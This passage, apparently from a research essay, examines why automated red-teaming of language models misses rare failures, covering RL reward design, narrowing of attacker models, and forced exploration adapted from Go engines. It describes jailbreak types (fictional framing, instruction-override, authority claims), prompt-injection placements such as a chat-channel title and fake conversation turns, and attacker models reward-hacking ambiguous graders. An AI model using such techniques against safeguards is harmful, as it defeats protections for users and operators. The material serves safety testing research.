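Repeating the measurement halfway through a test would show whether the earlier steps made the attack more likely. Suppose GPT-5.5 had a one-in-a-million chance of writing such an attack as its first draft, but a one-in-a-hundred chance after seeing ten replies from the target. The feedback would then have made the attack 10,000 times more likely. If the chance on the first draft were already one in a hundred, training would mostly have made a familiar attack more frequent.

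Clay and colleagues made the simplest version of this measurement in their experiment with the film line. They also raised or lowered each model's chance of producing the line before training, to test how much the starting probability mattered. Nobody has published a comparable experiment for GPT-Red.

### Where there are no steps to follow

Some failures have no detectable intermediate step. For example, someone might plant a fault in a target that only one exact password triggers. The target gives the same reply, with the same token probabilities, whether a password has one wrong character or is completely wrong. One can still define a level for passwords with half the characters right, and the splitting identity still holds. But the target's output doesn't show which attempts reach that level, so the search has no basis for keeping them.

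In other cases, an attack can make partial progress, but the reward doesn't measure it. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) used three levels of reward: the lowest for output with no usable attack, a slightly higher one for a well-formed attack that failed, and the highest for success. The middle level rewards only correct formatting, so a near miss earns no more than a well-formed attack with no chance of working. Training still made the attacker model more successful, even on goals it hadn't trained on. But the untrained model could already write some successful attacks, so training didn't start from a success rate of zero.

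Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that hiding the intermediate scores can turn an easy problem into a practically impossible one. Their example has only two steps and a reward that depends on d features. The number of attempts the learner needs grows roughly with d² if it sees a score after each step, but exponentially with d if it sees only the total at the end.

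They also prove that a final score is enough when coverability is small. Coverability measures how well a single distribution could cover everything the allowed strategies might do. For the toy target, if every combination is an allowed strategy, coverability is 100,000, so the guarantee is no better than guessing uniformly at random.

Methods that compute their own step scores may also need a first success. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small model maps with ten paths leading out from a centre, each ten points long, and asked it for the path to a particular end point. The model never found the right path. Two of the methods they tried score a step by continuing from it several times and checking whether success has become more frequent. Since no continuation succeeded, every step scored zero.

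Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger models to write the continuations for one of the methods. These models could solve about 65% and 85% of the maps, and 50% to 60% of steps received nonzero scores. The small model still didn't learn the task, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the stronger models behaved too differently from the one in training for their scores to be useful. Sun and colleagues' partial credit avoided this problem because a program can pass some tests before any program has passed them all.

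Mixing in easier maps, with five paths of five points each, did work. The small model learned those first and then solved the hard ones, with no change to the training method. But maps with two paths of five points didn't help, because the model learned to check only two paths. Maps with five paths of two points didn't help either, because the model could look up the answer. Sun and colleagues similarly found that, of two families of practice puzzles of about equal difficulty, only one led to success on the hard puzzles. A red team could start with a weaker target or a milder goal, but if it doesn't know what failure it is looking for, it can't tell in advance which easier task will lead to it.

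A partial score that points the wrong way can be worse than none. Splitting requires every level to contain the failure. Suppose that the toy target's judge gives some credit for slightly rude replies, and that English prompts draw most of them. A search that keeps its highest-scoring prompts and holds their language fixed will keep English, and its chance of finding the rare combination falls from one in ten million to zero. (In the D-chain, even accurate early rewards lead a search away from the best result.)

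Rewarding closeness can also leave a search stuck at near matches. Clay and colleagues found that a model they had already taught the film line produced an exact copy less often with partial credit than with an all-or-nothing reward, probably because a near copy received almost as much reward. One remedy is to switch to an all-or-nothing reward at the end, as Sun and colleagues did.

A flawed judge is harder to correct. OpenAI found that its attacker models commonly exploited ambiguous rules. In one example, the target had instructions not to use Unicode symbols or pictograms, and the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. The grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation, so the attack was scored as a success even though it had not exposed a real fault.

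A search that learns its own scoring model can get stuck for a different reason. Chen and colleagues show that if an algorithm fits a model of the reward to its results and then explores where that model looks most promising, in the worst case it never collects the data that would correct the model, however many attempts it makes.

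## How training an attacker narrows what it tries

An attacker model can reach an improbable attack step by step only if it tries enough different attacks to find the intermediate steps. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce this variety.

### The best that training could do

Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, partly so that the attacker model goes on writing sensible text. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

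KL(π, prior) = Σ π(x) ln( π(x) / prior(x) )

Here π is the attacker model's distribution during training. The aim is to maximise

average reward under π − β × KL(π, prior)

where a larger β holds the model closer to its prior. The best possible distribution is the one that Foster and colleagues use in their lower bound:

π\*(x) = prior(x) × e^(reward(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why it is the best, rewrite the quantity to maximise as

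β ln Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first term is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π\*.

The formula multiplies each attack's prior, so an attack with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, but any positive prior can grow. Suppose the toy failure alone earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.05. Its weight is then 10⁻⁷ × e²⁰, or about 48.5, while everything else together has a weight of about 1. The best distribution therefore puts about 98% of its probability on an attack whose prior was one in ten million.

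Adding an easier fault changes this result. If 1% of the attacker model's prompts trigger a fault that also earns a reward of 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities of both failures by the same factor. The toy failure remains 100,000 times less likely than the easier one, so its probability rises only to about one in 100,000. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, with a pass-or-fail reward, the best distribution multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, which is never below 1.

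Ideal training would therefore never make a working attack less likely, but real training can, because it learns only from the attacks the model has sampled. However, a language model's responses all depend on the same weights, so rewarding one attack can also raise the probability of similar attacks that the model has never sampled. The formula does not include this effect.

### Drawing the attack is not enough

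Tava's experiments show how an actual update works. They use an attacker model with 14 billion parameters, a small open-weight chatbot as the target, and a classifier as the judge. The attacker produces 1,536 attacks per iteration, or 36,864 over 24 iterations. If each attack kept a one-in-ten-million chance of being the toy failure, the whole run would have a 0.4% chance of including it.

Suppose it did turn up. The training compares each attack with the other 15 on the same harmful behaviour, using

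(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

One success among 16 attacks gets a score of about 3.9, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. The success should therefore receive a strong push. But the procedure skips an update if fewer than 64 attacks have a nonzero score. If the toy failure were the target's only fault, its first appearance would yield just 16 such attacks, and the attacker model would learn nothing from it. (The red team would still have the successful attack on record.)

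If easier faults supplied more successes, the update would go ahead, but with at most 512 attacks, picked at random from those with nonzero scores. Tava's runs usually had about 1,170 to 1,490 such attacks, so a single rare success would have had only a 34% to 44% chance of being picked. These limits make training more stable and do little harm when successes are common.

### What became rarer

Tava's first study, which had three training runs, sorted successful attacks into seven types by their similarity to short descriptions. The table pools the three runs. Its counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

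| Type of attack | Share of successes, first three updates | Share of successes, last three updates | Number of successes, first and last three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical or fictional framing | 14.4% | 63.2% | 78 and 3,550 |
| Change of format, such as a translation or list | 53.2% | 15.7% | 288 and 880 |
| Telling the target to ignore its instructions | 16.8% | 7.7% | 91 and 430 |
| Harmless-looking backstory | 10.4% | 11.1% | 56 and 620 |
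| Role play | 3.9% | 2.2% | 21 and 120 |
| Disguised wording | 0.6% | 0.1% | 3 and 3 to 8 |
| Claims of authority | 0.7% | 0.0% | 4 and at most 2 |

One type came to dominate, but five of the seven produced more successes at the end than at the start, even where their share of the total fell, because the attacker model had become much more successful overall. The two rarest types had too few successes to show a trend.

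The variety within each type shrank more clearly. In one run, the mix of types became more even, but the average distance between attacks of the same type on the same behaviour fell from 0.208 to 0.130. A red team that counted only broad types would have missed this. The runs also ended with different mixes of types, with fictional framing accounting for 79% of successes in one and 32% in another. Several separate runs may therefore cover a wider range of attacks than a single long run.

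In two of the three runs, diversity rose before it fell, with a rise of 66% in one case. This may be because successes were rare at first. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a correct answer starts with a 10% probability. Rewarding it raises its probability to 50%, which makes the distribution more even, and rewarding it again by the same factor raises its probability to 90%, which concentrates the distribution.

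### Where the narrowing comes from

Tava's second study compared three versions of the training. In the first, the target stayed fixed. In the second, the target also trained, learning to refuse attacks that had worked. The third was the same as the second, but with half the learning rate for the attacker model. Diversity is again the average distance between attacks on the same behaviour, relative to its value before training.

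| Training | Diversity after 12 iterations | Diversity after 24 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Target also trains | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Target also trains, slower attacker | 0.995 | 0.705 |

Repairing the target delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. (OpenAI likewise found that GPT-Red's attacks narrowed against a single target even though both models were learning.) The slower attacker model kept more variety, but 53% of its attacks worked at the end, compared with 84% for the faster one.

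Tava thinks the narrowing starts with the reward. If an attack's nearest neighbour in the previous iteration had succeeded, the attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks on the same behaviour. This advantage was about the same whether the target was fixed or also trained. In the three earlier runs, successful attacks were also closer together than attacks in general at all 72 updates. Training on successes therefore pulled the attacker model towards a smaller range of attacks from the start.

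Over the last four iterations with a training target, 83% to 88% of attacks began with the same four words. Late in that run, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, while those with other openings still succeeded 52% of the time. This modest difference was enough for one pattern to dominate, although a red team looking for unknown faults would gain more from the less common openings.

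The share of attacks that didn't use the most common opening fell from at least 84% around iterations 7 to 11 to at most 17% at the end. So the likelihood of an attack that needed a different opening fell, on average, by a factor of about five or slightly more. This drop is small compared with the toy failure's original odds, but some attacks may have become far rarer while others hardly changed.

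Each version was run only once, and results varied a lot between runs. The fixed-target and training-target versions had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet their diversity already differed by 0.16. The three earlier runs with a training target had diversity between 0.70 and 0.76 at iteration 12, so the 0.891 was unusually high. The typical benefit of repairing the target is therefore probably smaller than the one in the table. Tava did not measure the probability of any particular attack before and after an update. The explanation fits the records, but testing it would require changing the reward and seeing whether the narrowing stops.

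### Does training lose solutions or find new ones?

Researchers have studied the same question more thoroughly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check each of a model's answers during training. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A problem corresponds to an attacker's goal, and a correct answer corresponds to a working attack. Researchers disagree about whether training lets the model reach answers it couldn't reach before, or only makes it give some of its existing answers more often.

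Wu and colleagues tested models on the same questions before and after training, counting a question as solved if the model answered it correctly at least once in a fixed number of attempts, usually thousands. A question counts as a gain if only the trained model solved it and as a loss if only the starting model did. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model with unusually long training, had 48 gains and 175 losses among 3,404 questions. Both the starting and trained models solved 2,388 questions, and neither solved the remaining 793.

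Losses exceeded gains in all eight comparisons. Chance alone would produce some of both, since a model can solve a hard question in one set of attempts and miss it in the next. But chance would produce about equal numbers, so it is unlikely to explain 48 gains against 175 losses. It could plausibly explain the results of other comparisons, such as 16 against 23.

These losses can be invisible in the usual success rate. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved 28% of questions on the first attempt, and the starting model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts per question, the trained model solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

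These counts probably understate what a red team would lose, because they count questions rather than different solutions. If the starting model could solve a problem in ten ways and the trained model in only one, the question still counts as kept, even though a red team would want all ten. Uncertainty about the next word also doesn't show that a model still explores widely. After ProRL's training, the average uncertainty at each token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the uncertainty over final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

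A model may have some chance of finding a solution even if nobody has seen it do so. If 8,192 attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of success is below about one in 2,700. The toy failure is more than 3,000 times rarer than that. In one dice puzzle, the starting model solved none of the questions with four attempts per question, 54% with 2,048 and all of them with 8,192. Someone who stopped at four attempts might have concluded that training had created a new ability.

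Wu and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step, so some unseen answers may have been impossible to sample in the test even though the unmodified model could produce them.

### Evidence that training can go further

The ProRL paper reported that long training, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model, reached solutions that sampling from the starting model did not. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites this among the best evidence for new abilities, along with training that gives extra reward to unlikely correct answers. It also warns that some claimed gains shrink or vanish when the starting and trained models get the same number of attempts. The 48 gains and 175 losses came from one of ProRL's own models, so that model did solve new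 problems, but it lost more than it gained.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain how the two can happen together. They followed problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 256 times in a row. A fair number became solvable early in ordinary training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. They argue that this happens because most updates go to problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success, so more training on that problem can't widen what the model solves, though it can still concentrate the model's answers.

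The trade-off was especially poor in the later stages of training. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, the average first-attempt score on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the score with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. The updated model scored higher than the starting model on the harder benchmarks when both had 256 attempts. The training lowered the probability of the wrong answers the model had drawn, which left more probability for all other answers. Tava's method can't learn from failures alone, because it gives a group of 16 failures a score of zero.

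However, learning from failed attempts helps only a little in finding a very rare target. If training rules out prompts that made up half of the attacker model's output, and the remaining prompts share that probability in proportion, each becomes only twice as likely. To make the toy failure 1,000 times more likely, training would have to rule out 99.9% of what the model normally writes. It could do better only if more of the probability happened to go to the right kind of prompt.

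Three other results from 2026 suggest where the gains come from:

- *Ring-Zero*, on a model with a trillion parameters, reports two phases. The share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while first-attempt accuracy kept rising. This is how *Ring-Zero* (2026) reconciles the two sides of the dispute.
- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. The starting model solved every one of them within 64 attempts.
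- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used small hints from a teacher to turn problems with no successes into problems with some, and ordinary training then widened what the model could solve.

The reward can also include a bonus for answers unlike the others. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) used such a bonus and obtained answers that were less probable under the starting model than those from ordinary training.

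Together, the results make it unlikely that the prior sets a fixed limit on what training can find. But "unsolvable" in these experiments means no success in a few hundred or a few thousand attempts, so a red team can't assume that methods that make such problems solvable would also work on one with odds of one in ten million.

### Attacks the attacker model refuses to write

An attacker model may give a failure a low prior probability because of earlier training for a different purpose. Most chatbots have had safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write an attack can look harmful. If the attacker model refuses 99.9% of the time on the topic required for the toy failure, and otherwise behaves as before, the failure's probability falls from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁰.

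Open refusals are easy to notice. Tava's program discarded messages that began with a standard refusal or were too short or too long. Across the three runs of Tava's first study, it discarded only 280 of 110,592 attempted attacks for these reasons. The attacker model's instructions described an authorised safety evaluation, which may have reduced refusals. Tava also left out chemical and biological requests, which may well be refused more often.

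A model can avoid an attack without refusing. It might write a milder version or choose a safer topic, and the filter would accept the result. Such avoidance doesn't show up as missing data, so a low refusal rate is weak evidence that safety training hasn't changed the prior.

Reinforcement learning can reduce an attacker model's refusals if some of its attempts on the same goal succeed, because a refusal then scores below average. If the model refuses every time, all the scores are equal and nothing changes. Success-based training is therefore least likely to undo safety training on the topics where safety training has worked best.

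### What a second attacker model adds

Adding a second model can help with refusals and other gaps in the prior. If a search divides its attempts equally between two models, its chance of finding a given failure on each attempt is the average of the two models' chances, which is at least half the better model's chance. If the second model gave the toy failure a probability of one in 100,000, the average search would fall from ten million attempts to about 200,000. If both models gave it one in ten million, adding the second would make no difference.

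The benefit therefore depends on how much the models differ, and several studies suggest that they often give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave 25 models a set of open-ended prompts and collected 50 answers from each model to each prompt. The 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight different models on average.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same prompt naturally resemble each other. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still passed the original study's similarity threshold. The original study's own pairs passed two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remained, but it's hard to say how much is unusual without a comparison with people.

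*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) makes such a comparison across 23 models and 13 languages. In every language, the models' answers were more alike than people's. Switching models made the answers more varied, with an average similarity of 0.750 between answers from different models, against 0.857 between two answers from the same model. Most pairs of models were still more alike than pairs of people.

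Rare answers matter more to a search than the average answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river, while 23 other comparisons each appeared in fewer than seven answers. Much of this variety came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once, so the choice of model and the form of the answer both affected how many unusual ideas appeared. These results don't show whether two models also agree about which attacks are nearly impossible.

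*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) gives a more direct comparison, describing 400 attempts by several models to break into the same deliberately vulnerable computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite was the most reliable, with full success in 85% of its runs and no refusals over content, but it never reused a password from one service on another. GPT-4o-mini fully succeeded in 56% of its runs but took 98 different routes in 100 runs. A red team that chose its attacker model by success rate alone would have picked Gemini Flash-Lite and missed any fault that required reusing a password.

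## Forcing the search to try what it rates low

A second attacker model helps only where its prior differs from the first one's. Forced exploration instead uses a rule that makes the search try some options regardless of their ratings. Game engines have used such rules since AlphaZero, mainly in training, and some red-teaming systems now apply the idea to lists of attack techniques.

### Noise at the root

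AlphaZero trains its policy network on the results of its own searches. If the network wrongly gives a good move a tiny prior, the search rarely visits that move, so training gets little evidence that could correct the mistake.

AlphaZero therefore adds noise to the prior at the root of each search, which is the position where it has to choose a move. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, give the formula as

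P(a) = (1 − ε) p(a) + ε η(a)

where p(a) is the network's prior for move a, η(a) is the noise and ε is the weight of the noise. KataGo uses the same formula with ε at 0.25, according to its creator, Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*.

The noise comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. The parameter α controls how even the numbers are. Both engines set α to 0.03 on an empty Go board, which makes the numbers very uneven. On average, about 19 of the 361 moves get more than 1% of the noise each, and only about two get more than 10%. Each search draws new noise, so the moves that get the most noise change from one search to the next.

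Suppose the network gives a move a prior of 0.0001 and the noise gives it 0.1. Its new prior is 0.75 × 0.0001 + 0.25 × 0.1, or about 0.025, which is 250 times higher. With KataGo's PUCT constant of 1.1 and a gap of 0.2 between the favourite move's value and the value assumed for the untried move, the search first tries the move after about 53 visits instead of 3.3 million. While the noise is on, KataGo further reduces the number of visits needed by valuing untried root moves at the position's average so far, without the usual deduction.

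### Why one try was not enough

Wu noticed in informal tests that the search could still miss a good move that the noise had boosted, because the move's first evaluation was sometimes poor and the search then dropped it. Noise raises a move's exploration bonus but does not raise its estimated value.

Take the move with the boosted prior of 0.025, and suppose its first evaluation is 0.3 below the favourite's. PUCT returns to it only when

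1.1 × 0.025 × √N / (1 + n) > 0.3

where N is the number of playouts (passes of the search) so far and n is the number that went to this move. KataGo's full searches began at 600 playouts per turn, and by then the move has had two. If it is a sacrifice that pays off several moves later, two playouts are very unlikely to reveal that.

KataGo's remedy is forced playouts. Once a root move has had at least one playout, KataGo guarantees it a minimum of

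√(k P N)

playouts, with k = 2 and P as the prior after the noise. Whenever a move has fewer, KataGo treats its rating as infinite, so the next playout goes there. In the example, the minimum is √(2 × 0.025 × 600), or about 5.5, so the move gets six playouts instead of two.

The rule makes the biggest difference for moves with low priors. If a poorly rated move's prior is 100 times lower, PUCT gives it about 100 times fewer visits, but its forced minimum is only 10 times lower. The minimum also grows more slowly than the total number of playouts, so a bad move's share of them falls towards zero. But the rule applies only to moves that have already had a playout, so it relies on the noise to give a move its first one.

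### Keeping exploration out of the lessons

Most of the moves that noise promotes are bad. AlphaZero trains its policy network to predict how the search divided its playouts, so each forced playout on a bad move would train the network to assign that move a slightly higher probability.

KataGo avoids this with policy target pruning, which reduces the playout counts before they become training data. It subtracts up to the forced minimum from every move except the favourite, the one with the most playouts, but stops before PUCT would rate the reduced move as high as the favourite. It then discards moves that have only one playout left. In the example, the six playouts shrink to the two that PUCT would have chosen anyway. If the extra playouts had shown that the move was better than the favourite, KataGo would have kept them all, and training would have raised the move's prior.

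KataGo surpassed an earlier program, ELF OpenGo, with about 1.4 years of computation on one graphics processor, compared with about 74 for ELF. This roughly 50-fold reduction comes from all of KataGo's improvements together, including changes to the network and extra prediction tasks. In Wu's comparison runs, each technique improved learning, so forced playouts with pruning contributed to the reduction, but the 50-fold figure doesn't measure their effect alone.

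A red team that trains its attacker model similarly needs to keep forced attempts separate from ordinary ones. In the training that Tava studied, a failed attack gets a negative score whenever other attacks on the same behaviour succeed. If forced attempts were scored in the same groups, their frequent failures would make the attacker model even less likely to propose such attacks.

### Exploration deeper in the game

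Noise and forced playouts act only at the root, so they wouldn't have helped Leela directly with the third move of Plaskett's puzzle while it was still searching from the first. In self-play every position in the game becomes a root in turn, but Trudeau and Bowling point out that AlphaZero always starts from the opening position and picks moves at random only in the first part of a game. It therefore sees little variety in late positions. The random moves also make both sides play worse, which slows learning.

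Go-Exploit keeps an archive of positions from earlier games or searches and starts many new games from them. The starting points provide variety, so the moves can be less random. Go-Exploit learned from fewer examples than AlphaZero in Connect Four and in Go on a small board, and its way of choosing starting positions also led to faster learning than KataGo's. A red team could similarly start some tests from the middle of saved conversations.

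KataGo used noise and forced playouts, yet its weakness to ring attacks persisted through years of self-play. One likely reason is that the noise changes each move separately, while a ring takes many coordinated moves. If noise gave each of ten necessary moves a one-in-a-hundred chance, the whole sequence would have a chance of one in 10²⁰. Starting some games from positions that already contained rings showed the network the whole pattern at once, and this helped.

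### A guaranteed minimum

The formula for the noisy prior is an example of a mixture. Suppose a search normally draws from a proposal distribution q, but for a share e of its attempts it draws from a second distribution u. The chance that an attempt is input x becomes

(1 − e) q(x) + e u(x) ≥ e u(x)

The minimum, e × u(x), doesn't depend on q, so it holds even if q gives x a tiny probability, truncation has set that probability to zero, or training keeps lowering it. With a fixed e, a search with unlimited attempts will therefore eventually try every input that u gives a positive probability.

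For the toy target, let u pick evenly among the 100,000 combinations. With e at 10%, the chance of the rare failure is

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁶

which is about 11 times the original chance. The price is small, because the search still makes 90% of its usual attempts. Anything it would have found by sampling from q takes at most 1/(1 − e) times as many attempts on average:

| Share of even draws (e) | Average attempts to find the rare failure | Extra attempts for what the prior finds easily |
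|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | none |
| 1% | 5 million | at most 1% |
| 10% | 917,000 | at most 11% |
| 50% | 198,000 | at most 100% |
| 100% | 100,000 | no upper limit |

If just 1% of the draws are even, the wait for a hit halves, because those draws contribute as much to the chance of a hit as all the others combined.

A red team might want to reduce e as the search goes on. This is safe in the long run only if its successive values add up without limit, as in the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the values are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they add up to only about 1.64, and the chance that the even draws ever produce the toy failure is about one in 60,000.

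The gain also depends on whether the search mixes whole combinations or single features. If it picks each of the three features separately, with a 10% chance of an even draw each time, the needed language has a probability of 0.0029, the needed format 0.014 and the needed topic 0.01. Their product is about 4 × 10⁻⁷, which makes the failure only four times as likely, compared with 11 times when the search mixes whole combinations. Separate draws seldom explore the language and the format in the same attempt. The ring attack has the same problem over many more steps.

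### What to spread the attempts over

In principle, u could be a uniform distribution over all strings of tokens. This would give every prompt a positive probability, but the minimum would be too small to be useful, and nearly all the strings drawn would be gibberish. Even if a trillion trillion of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-token strings made the target fail, a uniform draw would hit one of them with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰.

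A search can explore a much smaller set of choices instead and leave the wording to the attacker model. It picks an instruction z from a list, such as a language, a format or a technique, and the attacker model writes a prompt x that follows the instruction. The minimum is then

e × u(z) × q(x | z)

where q(x | z) is the probability that the attacker model writes x when given z. The list corrects the attacker model's reluctance to choose z, but not its inability or refusal to carry z out. If the model can't write the needed language at all, the last factor is zero.

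The list doesn't have to cover everything. In the toy example, choosing only the language evenly, and leaving format and topic to the prior, gives the failure a chance of 1/50 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 500,000. Choosing the format evenly too raises the chance to one in 100,000. Choosing the topic evenly as well wouldn't raise it further, because the prior already gives the needed topic the same probability as an even choice would.

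Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method by Samvelyan and colleagues, applied this idea to chatbots. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes the method as seeking an attack for every cell of a hand-made archive, a grid with risk categories along one side and attack styles along the other. An attack competes only with others in the same cell, so one very successful style can't push out the rest.

### Sweeping a list of techniques

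AutoPI (November 2026) gives the clearest comparison of forced exploration with its opposite. It attacks AI agents by prompt injection, using PIAtlas, a list that sorts injections by how the attacker builds the text. The list has six classes, such as social engineering and disguised text, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

For each scenario, AutoPI first tries a seed, a ready-made attack that comes with the benchmark. Then, for every sub-technique on the list, the attacker model receives a definition, usually with one example, and writes one line to match. Finally, AutoPI rewrites each failed line up to three times, keeping to the same sub-technique and using a judge's explanation of why the line failed. This allows up to 1 + 132 + 396 = 529 attempts, but the search stops as soon as one succeeds.

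Damianakis and Psounis compared this with a strategy that spends all its attempts on rewriting the seed. Both used the same attacker model, Qwen3.6-35B, against the same target, another copy of Qwen3.6-35B, in about 950 scenarios from a benchmark called AgentDojo. Besides the attack success rate, they measured technique coverage, the share of listed techniques with at least one success:

| Strategy | Attempts per scenario, at most | Attack success rate | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
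|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 1 | 10.4% | 5 |
| Sweep without rewriting | 133 | 24.4% | 26 |
| Sweep with rewriting | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| Rewriting the seed | 529 | 67.0% | 20 |

Rewriting the seed broke far more scenarios, but 99% of its successes kept one of the seed's techniques. Rewriting produced 20 techniques in total, all by the hundredth attempt. The next 429 attempts per scenario broke more scenarios but added no new techniques. The sweep had found 24 techniques by the hundredth attempt and kept finding more.

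Running both strategies broke 70.6% of scenarios, compared with 68.2% for a slightly longer run of seed rewriting alone. The sweep added only about 23 scenarios, but it raised the number of working techniques from 20 to 32. It therefore helps a red team little in finding which scenarios are vulnerable, but a lot in finding which kinds of attack still work.

The rewriting strategy owed its advantage to a good seed. On a second benchmark, IPI Arena, the same seed broke none of the 41 scenarios. With 529 attempts each, rewriting the seed broke 12 scenarios and the sweep broke 14. The sweep also covered slightly more techniques for the same number of successes. A difference of two scenarios is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the expectation that rewriting depends on starting close to an attack that works.

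### Did the list change what the model tried?

The comparison with trained attackers is consistent with the narrowing that Tava measured. Climbing the Hill, an attacker model that Yin and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, broke 87.4% of the AgentDojo scenarios within 100 attempts, about twice as many as the sweep did. Its successful attacks used 21 techniques, but more than 99% of those attacks included a claim of authority.

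PIMiner and AutoDojo, two other attackers in the comparison, also used Qwen3.6-35B to write their attacks, so their results roughly show what AutoPI's model does without the list. In one of the six classes, the attacker asks the target to act within a fiction, a role or a game. AutoPI's sweep had 16 successes in this class, spread over all four of its techniques, while PIMiner had one and AutoDojo none. The sweep also broke a scenario with an instruction written entirely in French, and none of the other attackers succeeded with language switching.

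This suggests that the list made the model try things it would otherwise seldom try. It isn't proof, because the counts include only successes and the other two systems let the model reason before it wrote. Damianakis and Psounis don't report how often the model would choose each technique without a list. One could measure this by asking the model for thousands of attacks without naming a technique, then sorting the results by technique. A technique the model picks once in a thousand attempts would be a much weaker test of forced exploration than one it picks once in ten million.

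Technique coverage may also favour AutoPI, since the same list of techniques guides its search and scores the results. To limit this, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label every successful attack from its text, without telling it which system wrote the attack or which technique was intended. More successes also mean more chances to cover a technique, so they compared the attackers at 98 successes each. The sweep still led, but by less, averaging 22.9 techniques against 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. On measures of textual difference that don't use the list, PIMiner equalled or beat the sweep across all scenarios combined, and the sweep led only in scenarios that the seed hadn't already broken.

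Forced exploration achieved little against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust target. The seed alone broke 4 of 97 scenarios, while the full sweep and seed rewriting each broke 6. The sweep's successes covered nine techniques, compared with five for seed rewriting, but six successes are too few to say much about the difference.

### Exploring and exploiting together

In *ASPIRE*, He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off with a different kind of list. Their system, built mainly at Google, first analyzes the target agent's tools and data sources. It then lists the places where an outsider could insert text, the harmful results that the agent's tools could produce, and methods of manipulation. Each test combines one item from each of these three categories, and a combination counts as one vulnerability if at least one of its tests succeeds.

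Two components propose the tests. One explores, favouring places and results with little evidence so far. The other exploits, by repairing near misses and checking whether known successes work elsewhere. He and colleagues ran each component alone and then both together:

| Components | Share of tests that succeeded | Different vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
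| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The success rates aren't comparable with AutoPI's, because they are calculated per test instead of per scenario. Within the table, exploring alone succeeded slightly less often but found more than three times as many vulnerabilities. Using both was best on each measure. If each component kept its usual limit of eight proposals per round, the combined version could run twice as many tests, which would explain some of the extra vulnerabilities but not the higher success rate.

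Part of ASPIRE's list has an advantage over a list of techniques because it can be drawn from the agent's specification, which lists the agent's tools and data sources much as the rules of Go define the legal moves. In one case, ASPIRE hid an attack in the title of a chat channel that contained no messages, and the agent acted on it. An attacker model might rarely propose a channel title on its own, but a systematic list of the places an agent reads includes it.

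The attacker model still influences the results when the search is forced to cover a list. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, the successes were concentrated on a few harmful results, while with Gemini 3.7 Flash they were spread much more evenly. The methods were about equally varied for both models.

Counting distinct vulnerabilities instead of successful tests can also change which defence looks best. PI-Guard, which detects injections, reduced the share of successful tests from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON reduced it only to 51.0%. But MELON removed more of the distinct vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard, as Damianakis and Psounis note.

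### One technique against all of them

An attacker that is free to choose its techniques can underuse a strong one. Damianakis and Psounis cite a result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). An adaptive attacker that could use any approach broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. An attacker restricted to imitating the structure of a conversation, so that planted text looks like a new turn, succeeded in 64% of the same scenarios.

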